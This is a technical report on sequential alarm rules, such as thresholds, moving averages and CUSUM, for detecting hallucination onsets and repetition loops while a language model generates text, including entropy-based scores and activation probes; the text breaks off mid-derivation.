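# Sequential alarm rules for detecting drift while a language model generates text

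## What counts as drift, an onset and an alarm

A large language model writes text one token at a time, each token being a word or part of one, so a second program, called a monitor, can check the output while it is still being written. The monitor computes a number at every token and raises an alarm when the numbers move far enough from those that healthy output normally gives. Healthy output is output that does not contain the failure in question. Drift is what the alarm should catch, and it means that the output has stopped behaving as healthy output would. An alarm in the middle of an answer can spare the reader the rest of it, or give an operator time to stop the model and restart it from an earlier point. However, the monitor works from only part of the answer, so it will sometimes interrupt one that had nothing wrong with it.

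### How a mistake stays in the text

At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. In the notation of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the step is

$$\hat{y}_t \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, X),$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is everything the model has produced so far, and $Q_\theta$ is the distribution that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, and a temperature below one makes the draw favour the leading candidates more strongly. Either way the chosen token joins the text, and the next distribution depends on it. A wrong date therefore conditions the rest of the answer just as a right one would. An early error can spread through later predictions, as the survey *Hallucinations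 in LLMs* (2026) points out, even when the decoder takes the likeliest token at every step.

Yes-or-no questions are the clearest case. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that, on questions that take several steps of reasoning, GPT-4 began its response with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time and ChatGPT 98.40%. The model gives its answer before doing that reasoning, and the explanation that follows has to agree with the answer.

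Longer answers show the same tendency more weakly. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Hard topics could produce this pattern without any mistake causing another, since a model that knows little about a subject gets many claims about it wrong. The increase remained when Chakrabarti counted only answers that contain both kinds of claim, which makes topic difficulty a weaker explanation but probably doesn't rule it out.

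Interventions are better evidence of cause. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, copied internal activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, between correct and hallucinated answers. Copying an activation from a hallucinated answer into a correct one made it wrong in 87.5% of trials, while copying in the other direction corrected the hallucinated answer in only 33.3%. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may well behave differently.

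Models do sometimes recover from errors. In the experiments of *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), another model planted an error in the first 100 tokens of a solution, for instance by changing 1.5 to 15. The model under test then continued the solution as if it had written the error itself, and the paper reports that models can correct such errors. But in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), solve rates stayed below 40% across four families of open models, even with the error located. Recovery also depends on where the new continuation starts. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes failed solutions to competition mathematics problems, each cut at ten evenly spaced points, with sixteen fresh continuations from every cut. In the solutions it displays, continuations from the early cuts often succeeded,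 but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. An alarm before that drop would leave a point from which a fresh continuation could still succeed.

### Drift inside an output and drift across outputs

Some outputs get worse gradually, with no single token at which the change occurs. On one of Chakrabarti's sets of long factual questions, about 11% of Qwen3-32B's claims at the start of a response lacked support, and that rate rose by about 153% over the response, to roughly 28%. To detect this kind of drift, a monitor needs a record of healthy behaviour and a measure of distance from it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies this approach to agents, which are models that act over many steps. It fits monitors on healthy episodes alone, and they raise an alarm when accumulated surprise grows too large.

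Other failures start at a definite token, where a response begins to make an unsupported claim, enters a loop that repeats until the token limit, or turns harmful. Both kinds of drift can occur in one output, since gradual drift may come before the first plainly wrong word. The case for early warning depends on whether it usually does, which is an empirical question.

Engineers also use "drift" to describe a system changing over many outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulates this by giving a question-answering model harder prompts from time 200 onwards. *ContextEcho* (2026) follows an assistant's persona through long coding sessions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted at the first step, while Opus 4.1 showed no onset within 1,500 steps. The rest of this report covers drift within a single output, whether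 gradual or starting at a specific token, and draws on work about conversations and deployments only where it is relevant to alarm rules.

"Drift" also has two narrower meanings that could cause confusion. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* uses it only for the harm a step inherits from earlier errors, as distinct from the new error the model makes at that step. Statisticians use it for the average change per step in a running sum, though "mean increment" is less ambiguous.

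### Where a failure begins

The onset of a failure is the position of its first token, as an annotator marks it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, uses human labels that mark each token as faithful or hallucinated. The onset is the position of the first hallucinated token, or infinity if there is none. For repetition loops, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) puts the onset at the first token of the first pass through the loop, although a reader at that point could not know that the passage would repeat.

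Annotators do not always agree on where an onset occurs. De Negri and colleagues had a language model propose each onset and people check it. When the annotating model and the reviewers both found a loop, the reviewers kept the proposed position in 74% of the responses from one model and 92% of those from another.

Even careful annotation can miss where an error begins, because the model may settle on the error before it is visible in the text. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives a question-answering example in which the model's uncertainty jumps at an early token that fixes the subject area (Britain), and again at a later one that selects the person (Nicola). The tokens in between follow almost automatically from the grammar. If the name is wrong, an annotator will mark the name, but the choice that led to it may have come several tokens earlier. The placement of an onset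 is therefore partly a convention, and every measurement of how early or late an alarm came depends on that convention.

### The first crossing of a threshold

The theory of such alarms comes from factory quality control. In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart at Bell Labs introduced charts that compare measurements from a production process with fixed limits. Measurements can stay within those limits for a long time despite a small, lasting fault. E. S. Page's 1954 paper "Continuous Inspection Schemes" addressed this problem by adding up evidence from successive items, using a rule that statisticians now call CUSUM. This work grew into quickest change detection, the study of how to detect when a stream of observations switches from one distribution to another at an unknown moment. The aim is to detect the change as soon as possible while rarely raising false alarms.

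Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this theory should become a standard layer in monitoring deployed models. She treats each completed interaction (a prompt, a response and any feedback) as one observation and asks whether the system's behaviour has changed since a reference period. She compares the problem with concept drift, the machine-learning term for a change in the data or in the relation between inputs and labels, but considers the language-model case broader because the model, its retrieval system, its tools or its refusal policy can also change. Her article is a position piece without experiments, so it supports the framework more than any particular monitor. Itkin applies the same idea within a single generation, where the change point is the onset.

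The definitions carry over with little alteration. A score is a number computed at each token from information available at that moment. The monitored statistic, $W_t$, is either the latest score or some accumulation of the scores so far, and the threshold $h$ is the level at which the monitor acts. The alarm time is

$$\tau = \min\{t : W_t \ge h\},$$

with $\tau = \infty$ if the statistic never gets there. Probabilists call this a first-passage time. It is also a stopping time, which means that whether the alarm comes at token $n$ depends on tokens 1 to $n$ and on nothing later. "The token with the highest score in the output" fails that test: at token 60 no monitor can know whether token 150 will score higher. A moving average centred on the current token fails it too, since half of the average lies in the future.

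The threshold determines how quickly a rule detects a change and how often it raises a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a noisy stream whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. This shift is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the paper's CUSUM rule raises an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would catch the change sooner, but on this run it also produces a false alarm at observation 112.

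### One output and four alarms

In an invented example, a model generates 200 tokens, and the first 119 are sound. An unsupported claim begins at token 120, and the sentence containing it ends at token 135. Four monitors run on the output. One raises an alarm at token 60, one at token 110, one at token 131, and one never does.

The alarm at 131 has a detection delay of 11 tokens. The alarms at 60 and 110 have leads of 60 and 10 tokens, which many authors write as −60 and −10 (alarm time minus onset). The monitor that raised no alarm missed the failure. Authors differ on whether to give credit for a lead.

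| Alarm at token | Change detection | Credit only inside the first failing sentence | Credit up to the end of that sentence | Credit only in the 32 tokens before the onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | false alarm | no credit | timely | too early |
| 110 | false alarm | no credit | timely | early warning |
| 131 | detection, delay 11 | hit | timely | too late |
| never | miss | miss | miss | miss |

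In change detection, an alarm before the change is false because the observations up to then came from the healthy distribution. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies this rule to dialogue turns and counts an alarm as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns after the change. The two middle columns correspond to how harmful text is monitored in practice, which De Negri and colleagues survey. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls inside the first unsafe sentence, and lists earlier alarms separately. Kavumba and colleagues, in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), accept any alarm up to the end of that sentence. The window in the last column is made up to fit the example. De Negri and colleagues use 256 tokens, which here would reach back past the first token and include the alarm at token 60 as well.

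The alarm at token 110 counts as false in change detection and as early under a warning window. By De Negri and colleagues' account, Itkin's evaluation would count it as a miss. If a stricter annotator places the onset at token 100, with the premise from which the bad claim follows, the same alarm is ten tokens late.

Whether the alarm at token 131 counts as a success also depends on the standard used. It is a success if we measure delay after the onset. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan et al., 2026) credits an alarm about a repetition loop only if it comes before the repetition starts, so by that standard the alarm fails. *PrefixGuard* (Huang et al., 2026) has labels only for whether an agent's run eventually failed, so it measures how early an alarm is by counting back from the end of the run. By that measure, the alarm at 131 is 69 tokens early.

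The average delay also depends on how early alarms and misses are counted. Xie and colleagues describe two classical measures. In Gary Lorden's, an alarm before the change counts as a delay of zero and is penalized only through a separate limit on false alarms. Moshe Pollak's averages only over runs with no alarm before the change, so it would exclude the alarms at 60 and 110. Lorden's original version counted an alarm at the change point itself as a delay of one, which would make the delay at 131 twelve tokens. The treatment of misses matters more. Itkin reports both the mean delay among detected failures and a mean that counts each miss as a delay of all the tokens remaining after the onset. Suppose a monitor reads two outputs like the invented one, and alarms at 131 on the first but raises no alarm on the second. The mean delay among detected failures is 11 tokens, but it rises to 45.5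 when the miss is counted as 80.

An alarm on a healthy output is the clearest kind of false alarm, because there is no onset to argue about. The false-alarm rate per output is the share of healthy outputs on which the monitor raises at least one alarm. The average run length to false alarm is the mean number of healthy tokens the monitor processes before raising one. A monitor that rarely raises false alarms per token can still interrupt a large share of healthy outputs if they are long, because each token is another chance for a false alarm.

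A single output cannot show whether the monitor detected an early sign of trouble at token 60 or whether it raises an alarm around that point on many outputs and this one happened to be bad. The only way to tell is to check how often it raises alarms on healthy outputs.

### Classifying, detecting and warning

Much of the disagreement over which alarms deserve credit goes away once the task is clear. De Negri and colleagues, whose PREWARN protocol scores alarms against the onset, distinguish three tasks. Response classification means deciding whether the finished output contains the failure. Failure detection means deciding, at token $t$, whether $t$ has reached the onset. Early warning means deciding whether $t$ falls in a stretch of chosen length just before the onset. In the invented output, the alarms at 60, 110 and 131 are equally good as classifications, since the output did fail. Only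 the alarm at 131 is a detection in the strict sense. The other two come before the onset, which leaves time to act before the model writes any of the unsupported claim.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* uses a different standard for a "warning". A signal must raise an alarm before the alarm on answer accuracy, keep its false-alarm calibration, and do both across models. Under this standard, a warning can come after the change itself.

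A monitor that recognises a problem well can still be useless for predicting it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to score patients' risk of sepsis, is a well-documented example. Kamran and colleagues (2024), cited by De Negri and colleagues, measured its AUROC, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.87 over all its predictions, 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before clinicians had ordered a first culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluid. It seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A monitor of generated text can likewise score well by raising its alarm on passages that are already visibly wrong.

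## The signals an alarm reads from each token

The cheapest scores come from probabilities that the model has already computed. Let $p_t$ be its distribution at token $t$, and $w_t$ the token drawn from it. The surprisal of the token, $-\log p_t(w_t)$, is near zero when the model gave it a probability close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. A monitor could simply add up surprisal, but a list of surnames is harder to predict than the end of a stock phrase, so the total would rise fastest on text that is unpredictable rather than wrong. An obvious remedy is to compare each surprisal with its expected value under the distribution, which is the entropy:

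$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The score then becomes $D_t = \log p_t(w_t) + H_t$. It is positive when the chosen token was more probable than expected and negative when it was less probable. A simple rule could raise an alarm whenever the running total of $D_t$ moves far from zero.

### Why the centred log-probability misses failures

Once the earlier tokens are fixed, $p_t$ is fixed too, and only the draw is random. Averaging over the draw weights each $\log p_t(v)$ by $p_t(v)$:

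$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_t(w_t)\mid \text{past}] = \sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v) = -H_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[D_t \mid \text{past}] = 0.$$

A running sum is a martingale if its next step always has mean zero, whatever came before. The proof assumes only that the model sampled each token from $p_t$, so it holds even if everything the model writes is false.

Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The likely token contributes $-0.105 + 0.325 = +0.220$, and the unlikely one contributes $-2.303 + 0.325 = -1.978$. The negative contribution is nine times as large but occurs a ninth as often, so the two cancel on average. If the model gives a date probability 0.9, that date contributes +0.220 whether it is right or wrong.

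The sum tests whether the tokens come from the stated distribution. If a fault in the sampling software made the two tokens equally likely while the model still assigned them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean increment would be −0.879, and after 100 such tokens the sum would be near −88. Under correct sampling, it would usually be within about 13 of zero. Ordinary decoding settings can also move the sum away from zero. Greedy decoding always takes the likelier token, so the sum in this example would rise by 22 over 100 tokens even if the text were sound. A temperature below one has a similar but weaker effect if the monitor computes its probabilities and entropy from the unadjusted distribution.

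Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove the long-run version of this result. As a text sampled from a model grows longer, its average surprisal converges to the average entropy of the distributions its tokens were sampled from. The proof assumes a limit on how improbable a sampled token can be, but not that the tokens are independent or that the statistics of the text stay constant. They propose using the result to detect machine-written text, since text from another source need not have this property. An operator monitoring a model does not need it for that purpose, because they already know where the text comes from.

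The weakness is clearest in repetition loops. In a confident loop, the model gives the next token a probability close to one, so the log-probability and the entropy both approach zero. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.999 and a single alternative has the rest, each repetition adds about 0.007 to the sum. A hundred repetitions add 0.7, roughly a third of the effect of one unlikely token in the earlier example.

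Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, tested the rule on synthetic token streams. Their alarm sounded when the sum left a band based on the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a martingale with bounded steps is likely to move in a given time. They generated 100 streams of each of four kinds: healthy text, confident loops, sustained uncertainty without repetition, and uncertainty that collapses into a loop. The rule raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and 42% of the confident loops, so in this test an alarm was evidence for healthy text over a confident loop.

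Ettifouri and colleagues constructed artificial streams to isolate the mechanism, so neither percentage estimates an error rate on real outputs. Repeated checking probably also contributed to the 63%, because a band that is valid at one chosen length is not valid at every length at once. A wider band would reduce the false alarms but would also miss some of the loops the rule caught, since it caught them only when the sum happened to cross the limit. The replacement detector in the same paper raised no alarms on healthy or merely uncertain streams and caught every loop, but it measures repetition directly, which is what the loops consisted of.

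### Entropy and its distribution over an output

Uncentred entropy reflects the model's uncertainty. A 90/10 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.325 nats, an even choice between two has 0.693, and an even choice among ten has 2.303. The monitor needs the model's output probabilities, or at least those of the most likely tokens, and some commercial services do not supply them.

Whether high or low entropy is a warning sign depends on the failure. Hallucination monitors treat high entropy as suspicious. To detect repetition loops, De Negri and colleagues look for low average entropy over a recent window, because models generate loops with high confidence. A rule that raises alarms on both high and low entropy would also interrupt a model that is confident because its output is correct.

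Entropy separates fabricated names, dates and citations from genuine ones much better in short answers than in long ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.94 on short trivia answers, 0.74 on long factual answers and 0.67 on long medical ones. One likely reason is that much of the uncertainty in a long answer concerns wording. A choice between "however" and "but" raises the entropy even though it doesn't affect the facts.

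The signal is also brief. Snel and Oh (2025), whom Itkin cites, found that the first token of a hallucinated passage is far easier to detect (AUROC near 0.8) than the tokens after it (near 0.5, or chance). Once the model has begun a wrong name, it can assign high probability to the tokens that complete it. A rule that adds up entropy may therefore get one informative token followed by several that carry almost no evidence.

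Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use the distribution of entropies over an output rather than each value alone. They first collect outputs that a judge has found free of hallucination and pool the entropies of all their tokens. From this pool they compute $\hat F_0(z)$, the share of tokens with entropy at most $z$. For a new output with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, the Calibrated Entropy Score is

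$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\,\hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

If the mean falls at the 70th percentile of healthy tokens and the maximum at the 98th, the score is $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.98} \approx 0.83$. Values near one suggest hallucination. If hallucinations are rare, one can calibrate on all outputs pooled together, without a judge.

The maximum becomes less useful as outputs get longer. Villani and colleagues assume that the token entropies of a healthy output are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the average value of $F_0(h_{\max})$ in a healthy output of $m$ tokens is $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.995 for 200. Nearly every long output contains at least one token with very high entropy, so the score depends almost entirely on the mean. A live monitor could compute the score on the text so far, but the maximum can never fall, so one harmless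 spike near the beginning would raise the score for the rest of the output.

The paper also proves that the false-positive rate falls exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, healthy mean entropy $\mu_0$ and a cut-off corresponding to mean entropy $\mu$, the bound is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right).$$

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a cut-off 0.2 nats above the healthy mean, the bound stays above 5% until the output reaches about 5,200 tokens. The experiments capped outputs at 128 or 256 tokens, so the theorem has little bearing on their error rates.

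Those experiments covered ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses for each of the 80 combinations. The entropy distributions of hallucinated and faithful responses differed significantly in 72 combinations, and in all 80 once the researchers removed the difference in means, so the shape of the distribution carries some information. But the difference was small, with a median of 0.10 for the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. As a detector, CES was not much better than average entropy. On Llama-3-8B its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79, and it beat length-normalised entropy on five of the eight datasets, by at most 0.021. Villani and colleagues used the same responses to build the reference distribution and to measure the AUROC, which may slightly inflate the AUROC.

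Villani and colleagues ranked CES statistically level with methods that generate several answers and compare them, and CES needs less computation. Like any test based on entropy, it cannot detect a falsehood that the model learned in training and states with confidence, because the entropies look normal. Villani and colleagues also warn that the score loses power on outputs shorter than ten tokens.

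### Repeated phrases

A monitor can detect a confident loop from the text alone. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and one of the rules that De Negri and colleagues test counts how often the n-gram ending at the current token has already occurred:

$$c_t = \#\{s<t : (w_{s-n+1},\dots,w_s) = (w_{t-n+1},\dots,w_t)\}.$$

A related score measures how many of the last $S$ tokens repeat earlier ones. Neither score needs access to the model, so both work on closed commercial systems as well as open ones.

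The loop itself cannot affect the count until $n$ tokens into its second pass. Since the onset is the start of the first pass, an alarm set off by the loop comes at least one cycle late. An earlier alarm would have to rely on milder repetition before the loop.

Healthy text also repeats itself, since lists, code and mathematical derivations reuse the same strings for good reasons. In the solutions that Ettifouri and colleagues examined, repeated n-grams, counted over the whole text, covered more than 60% even of correct answers. To measure true loops, they instead used the share of the output taken up by the longest block that repeats back to back. In the compressed version of their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this share averaged 0.002 on correct answers and 0.024 on incorrect ones.

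Even the incorrect answers contained little looping. The more common problem was that the model ran out of tokens before finishing, which happened in 49% of incorrect answers and 6% of correct ones. A repetition score can't detect rambling that keeps using new words, or a false sentence that appears only once.

### Scores that combine several signals

Since uncertainty and repetition reveal different failures, Ettifouri and colleagues combine them in the score for their replacement detector:

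$$a_t = \min(1,\; 0.7\,r_t + 0.3\,u_t).$$

$r_t$ measures how much of a recent window consists of recurring n-grams, and $u_t$ measures how far entropy jumps above its recent level. The monitor needs the output probabilities as well as the text.

If $u_t$ cannot exceed one, the weights prevent uncertainty alone from setting off the detector. An entropy spike without repetition then scores at most 0.3, and after calibration on healthy outputs, only scores above 0.41 count as evidence for an alarm. Even during the largest possible spike, $r_t$ must reach about 0.16 before the score counts. This explains why the detector raised no alarm on the uncertain synthetic streams. Ettifouri and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable for a loop detector. It would be a serious gap in a monitor for invented facts, since entropy-based hallucination detectors rely on that kind of uncertainty.

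The same group scores whole windows of text in Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*. Each window has 64 tokens and begins 32 tokens after the previous one. Writing $\bar\ell_j$ for the average log-probability of the chosen tokens in window $j$, the score is

$$s_j = 0.15\,\bar H_j + 0.10\,(-\bar\ell_j) + 0.20\,R_j + 0.35\,C_j + 0.18\,L_j^+ + 0.02\,L_j^-.$$

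$R_j$ measures repeated runs of six to eight tokens, $C_j$ measures any increase in the model's confidence when it repeats a phrase, and $L_j^+$ and $L_j^-$ measure upward and downward shifts in entropy. $C_j$ has the largest weight, which helps distinguish a self-reinforcing loop from a derivation that only reuses its notation.

Of the six terms, average surprisal $-\bar\ell_j$ mostly repeats average entropy $\bar H_j$ with added noise, because the proof for the centred score shows that the two have the same expected value in sampled text. Both also fall towards zero when the model loops confidently, which lowers the score while the repetition terms raise it. Because the score covers a window, the monitor gets its first value at token 64 and a new one only every 32 tokens after that.

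It isn't clear that the extra terms help. The system rewrites part of a solution after an alarm. On 500 mathematics problems, the full monitor raised alarms on 107 solutions, and the system reached 56.2% accuracy. With a monitor that used repetition alone, there were 35 alarms and accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 55.2% with no monitor. The accuracies differ by only one to five problems, and they depend on the repair as well as the signal. On Omni-MATH, a harder set, the full system did no better than ordinary decoding. Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that errors there may come from a lack of ability rather than from repetition, in which case this kind of score would detect few of them.

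### Comparing the text with a source

None of the scores so far checks what a sentence claims. If the model is summarising a document or answering questions about one, a monitor can compare the output with that document. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, computes 33 features per token without any access to the model that wrote the text. Twenty describe the text, beginning with the overlap indicator

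$$o_t = \mathbf{1}[w_t \in C],$$

which is one if the word appears in the source document $C$ and zero otherwise. Others track how quickly new words accumulate. Seven features come from an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one passage supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The remaining six come from TinyLlama, a small language model that reads the text and supplies its own probabilities.

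Each feature is weak by itself. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with human-marked hallucinations, the best feature, a score for drops in entailment, had an AUROC of 0.641. Word overlap had 0.597. TinyLlama's entropy had only 0.551, which is unsurprising because its uncertainty need not match that of the model that wrote the answers.

Combining the features in a logistic regression raised the AUROC to 0.730, and a recurrent network that processes the whole sequence reached 0.840. Context helps because hallucinated words cluster. In this data, a word had a 90.2% chance of being hallucinated if the previous word was, and a 0.6% chance otherwise. When Itkin shuffled the tokens, the network's AUROC fell to 0.791.

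The network that scored 0.840 cannot be used in a live monitor, because it processes the text in both directions and so uses words that come later. A forward-only version scored 0.802. Even that may overstate performance during generation, because the features include a token's relative position in the output, which depends on the final length, and entailment scores for whole sentences, which a monitor cannot compute until the sentence ends. Itkin's study of hallucination onset uses the same 33 features and may have the same problem.

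These features can detect a confident statement that contradicts the source, which entropy would probably miss. They are much less useful without a source to compare with. Word overlap cannot detect a false sentence assembled from the document's own words, such as one that swaps the buyer and the seller. The entailment model might, but it receives only the first 400 words of the source, so it will miss contradictions with anything later. When Itkin trained the network on RAGTruth and tested it on a different dataset, the AUROC dropped to 0.634.

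### Probes on the model's activations

The signals that perform best on long answers come from inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Obeso and colleagues compute, for token $i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They place the probe about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The model computes these activations anyway, so the extra cost is negligible, but the operator needs access to the model's internals.

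Training requires labels for individual tokens. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for every name, date and citation in a set of long answers and mark those it could not support. An annotated phrase is often longer than the actual mistake: in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Their training loss therefore has two parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i) + \omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\!\left(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\right),$$

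where BCE is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of token $i$ and phrase $s$, and $w_i$ gives extra weight to tokens inside an annotated phrase. The first sum asks for a correct score at every token. The second asks only that at least one token in a fabricated phrase score high and that every token in a genuine phrase score low. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe gradually learns to concentrate on the most informative token.

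The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of errors detected at a 10% false-positive rate. Semantic entropy measures how much several generated answers differ in meaning. Adapters are small trainable additions to the model's earlier layers.

| Test set | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71, 30% | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
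| Long medical answers | 0.65, 24% | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84, 55% | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.69, 32% | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

The probes were never trained on mathematical errors, so the mathematics result suggests that they detect something broader than whether a name is real. A probe on one model can also be used on text generated by another, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. An operator could monitor a closed system by passing its output through an open model with a probe, though this requires running a second model.

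Adapters improve most of the results but complicate deployment. Adapters that run inside the model generating the text change its output, so Obeso and colleagues add a penalty during training to limit the change. De Negri and colleagues run the adapted layers separately, which leaves the generating model unchanged but requires a second pass over each token.

A probe can also learn to anticipate a failure. De Negri and colleagues labeled tokens as positive starting 256 tokens before a loop begins, which trains the probe to give high scores before any repetition is visible. How early the alarms come and which layer is best for the probe both vary by model. The team selected layer 15 of 32 for Apertus and Llama and layer 5 of 32 for Mistral, all much earlier in the network than the position Obeso and colleagues chose for detecting fabricated entities.

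A probe's labels limit what it can detect. Obeso and colleagues label entities, so their probe may miss a sentence that states a false relationship between two real people. The labels are also noisy. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the annotation process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

For the long answers, the false-positive rate in the table applies to each entity, not to each output. A healthy answer that names 20 real people, places and dates gives the probe 20 chances to be wrong. If the false-positive rate were 10% and the mistakes were independent, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first high score would interrupt 88% of such answers.

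## Adding up evidence until it crosses a threshold

A monitor that raises an alarm at the first high score uses only one token's score at a time. A low threshold makes it interrupt too many healthy outputs, while a high one limits it to failures that produce a token with an extreme score. Many failures instead raise every score slightly, which the monitor can detect only by combining scores from several tokens. The rules for combining them differ mainly in how much of the past they count.

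In an invented example for comparing the rules, each token's score has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the others. The mean score is 0 in healthy text and 1 from the onset onwards. The two distributions overlap heavily, with about 31% of healthy tokens scoring above 0.5 and about 31% of failing tokens scoring below it.

The comparison is fair only if every rule raises false alarms equally often. Suppose the operator will accept an alarm on 5% of healthy outputs of 500 tokens. For CUSUM and similar rules with a high threshold, Xie and colleagues explain, the time to a false alarm has a nearly exponential distribution. The chance of a false alarm at the next token therefore hardly depends on how many healthy tokens have already passed. If $A$ is the average run length to false alarm, the probability of at least one alarm in $m$ healthy tokens is about

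$$1 - e^{-m/A}.$$

Setting the probability of a false alarm to 0.05 with $m = 500$ gives a run length of $A \approx 9{,}750$, nearly twenty times the length of the output. With a run length of 500, false alarms would interrupt 63% of these outputs.

### Single scores, runs and moving averages

The simplest rule, a version of Shewhart's chart, compares each score $s_t$ with a threshold $b$:

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge b\}.$$

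In the example, $b$ must be 3.71 for a healthy token to reach it only once in 9,750. A failing token reaches it with probability 0.0033, so the alarm takes about 300 tokens on average. The rule works much better on abrupt failures. If the failing mean were 4 instead of 1, the first failing token would set off the alarm 61% of the time. Xie and colleagues report that, among rules with the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio of the current observation has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs. That matters for fabricated names, where the first token can carry most of the evidence.

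Another rule flags every token whose score reaches a lower level $c$ and raises an alarm after $m$ flagged tokens in a row. If each token has an independent probability $p$ of being flagged, the average wait for such a run is

$$\frac{p^{-m} - 1}{1-p}.$$

With $c = 1.26$ and $m = 4$, the rule flags about 10% of healthy tokens and 40% of failing ones. It meets the false-alarm target and takes about 65 tokens to detect the failure, compared with 300 before. The rule still discards information, because one unflagged token resets the count to zero and a score of 5 counts no more than a score of 1.3.

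A moving average keeps the size of each score:

$$M_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} s_i.$$

The run length of a moving average is hard to calculate because neighbouring windows share most of their tokens. According to *Approximations for the boundary crossing probabilities of moving sums of random variables* (2019), formulas that treat time as continuous are inaccurate for short windows unless corrected for discrete steps. With such a correction, the threshold for the average is roughly 1.6 for a 5-token window, 0.77 for 20 tokens and 0.30 for 100. The 5-token threshold is above the mean score of 1 during failure, so an alarm occurs only if the scores in the window happen to be unusually high. The expected average reaches the threshold about 15 tokens after the onset with a 20-token window, and about 30 tokens after it with a 100-token window, because healthy scores stay in the larger window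 longer.

The best window therefore depends on how strongly the failure affects the score, which the operator rarely knows in advance. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, describe the same choice as a trade-off between computation and detection power. An exponentially weighted average, $Z_t = \lambda s_t + (1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}$, avoids a sharp cut-off by giving older scores less weight. It doesn't require storing a window of scores, but the operator still has to choose $\lambda$, which, like the window length, controls how much past scores count.

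### Why a running sum needs resets

If the operator knows how scores behave in both kinds of text, the natural quantity to add up is the log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(s) = \log\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)},$$

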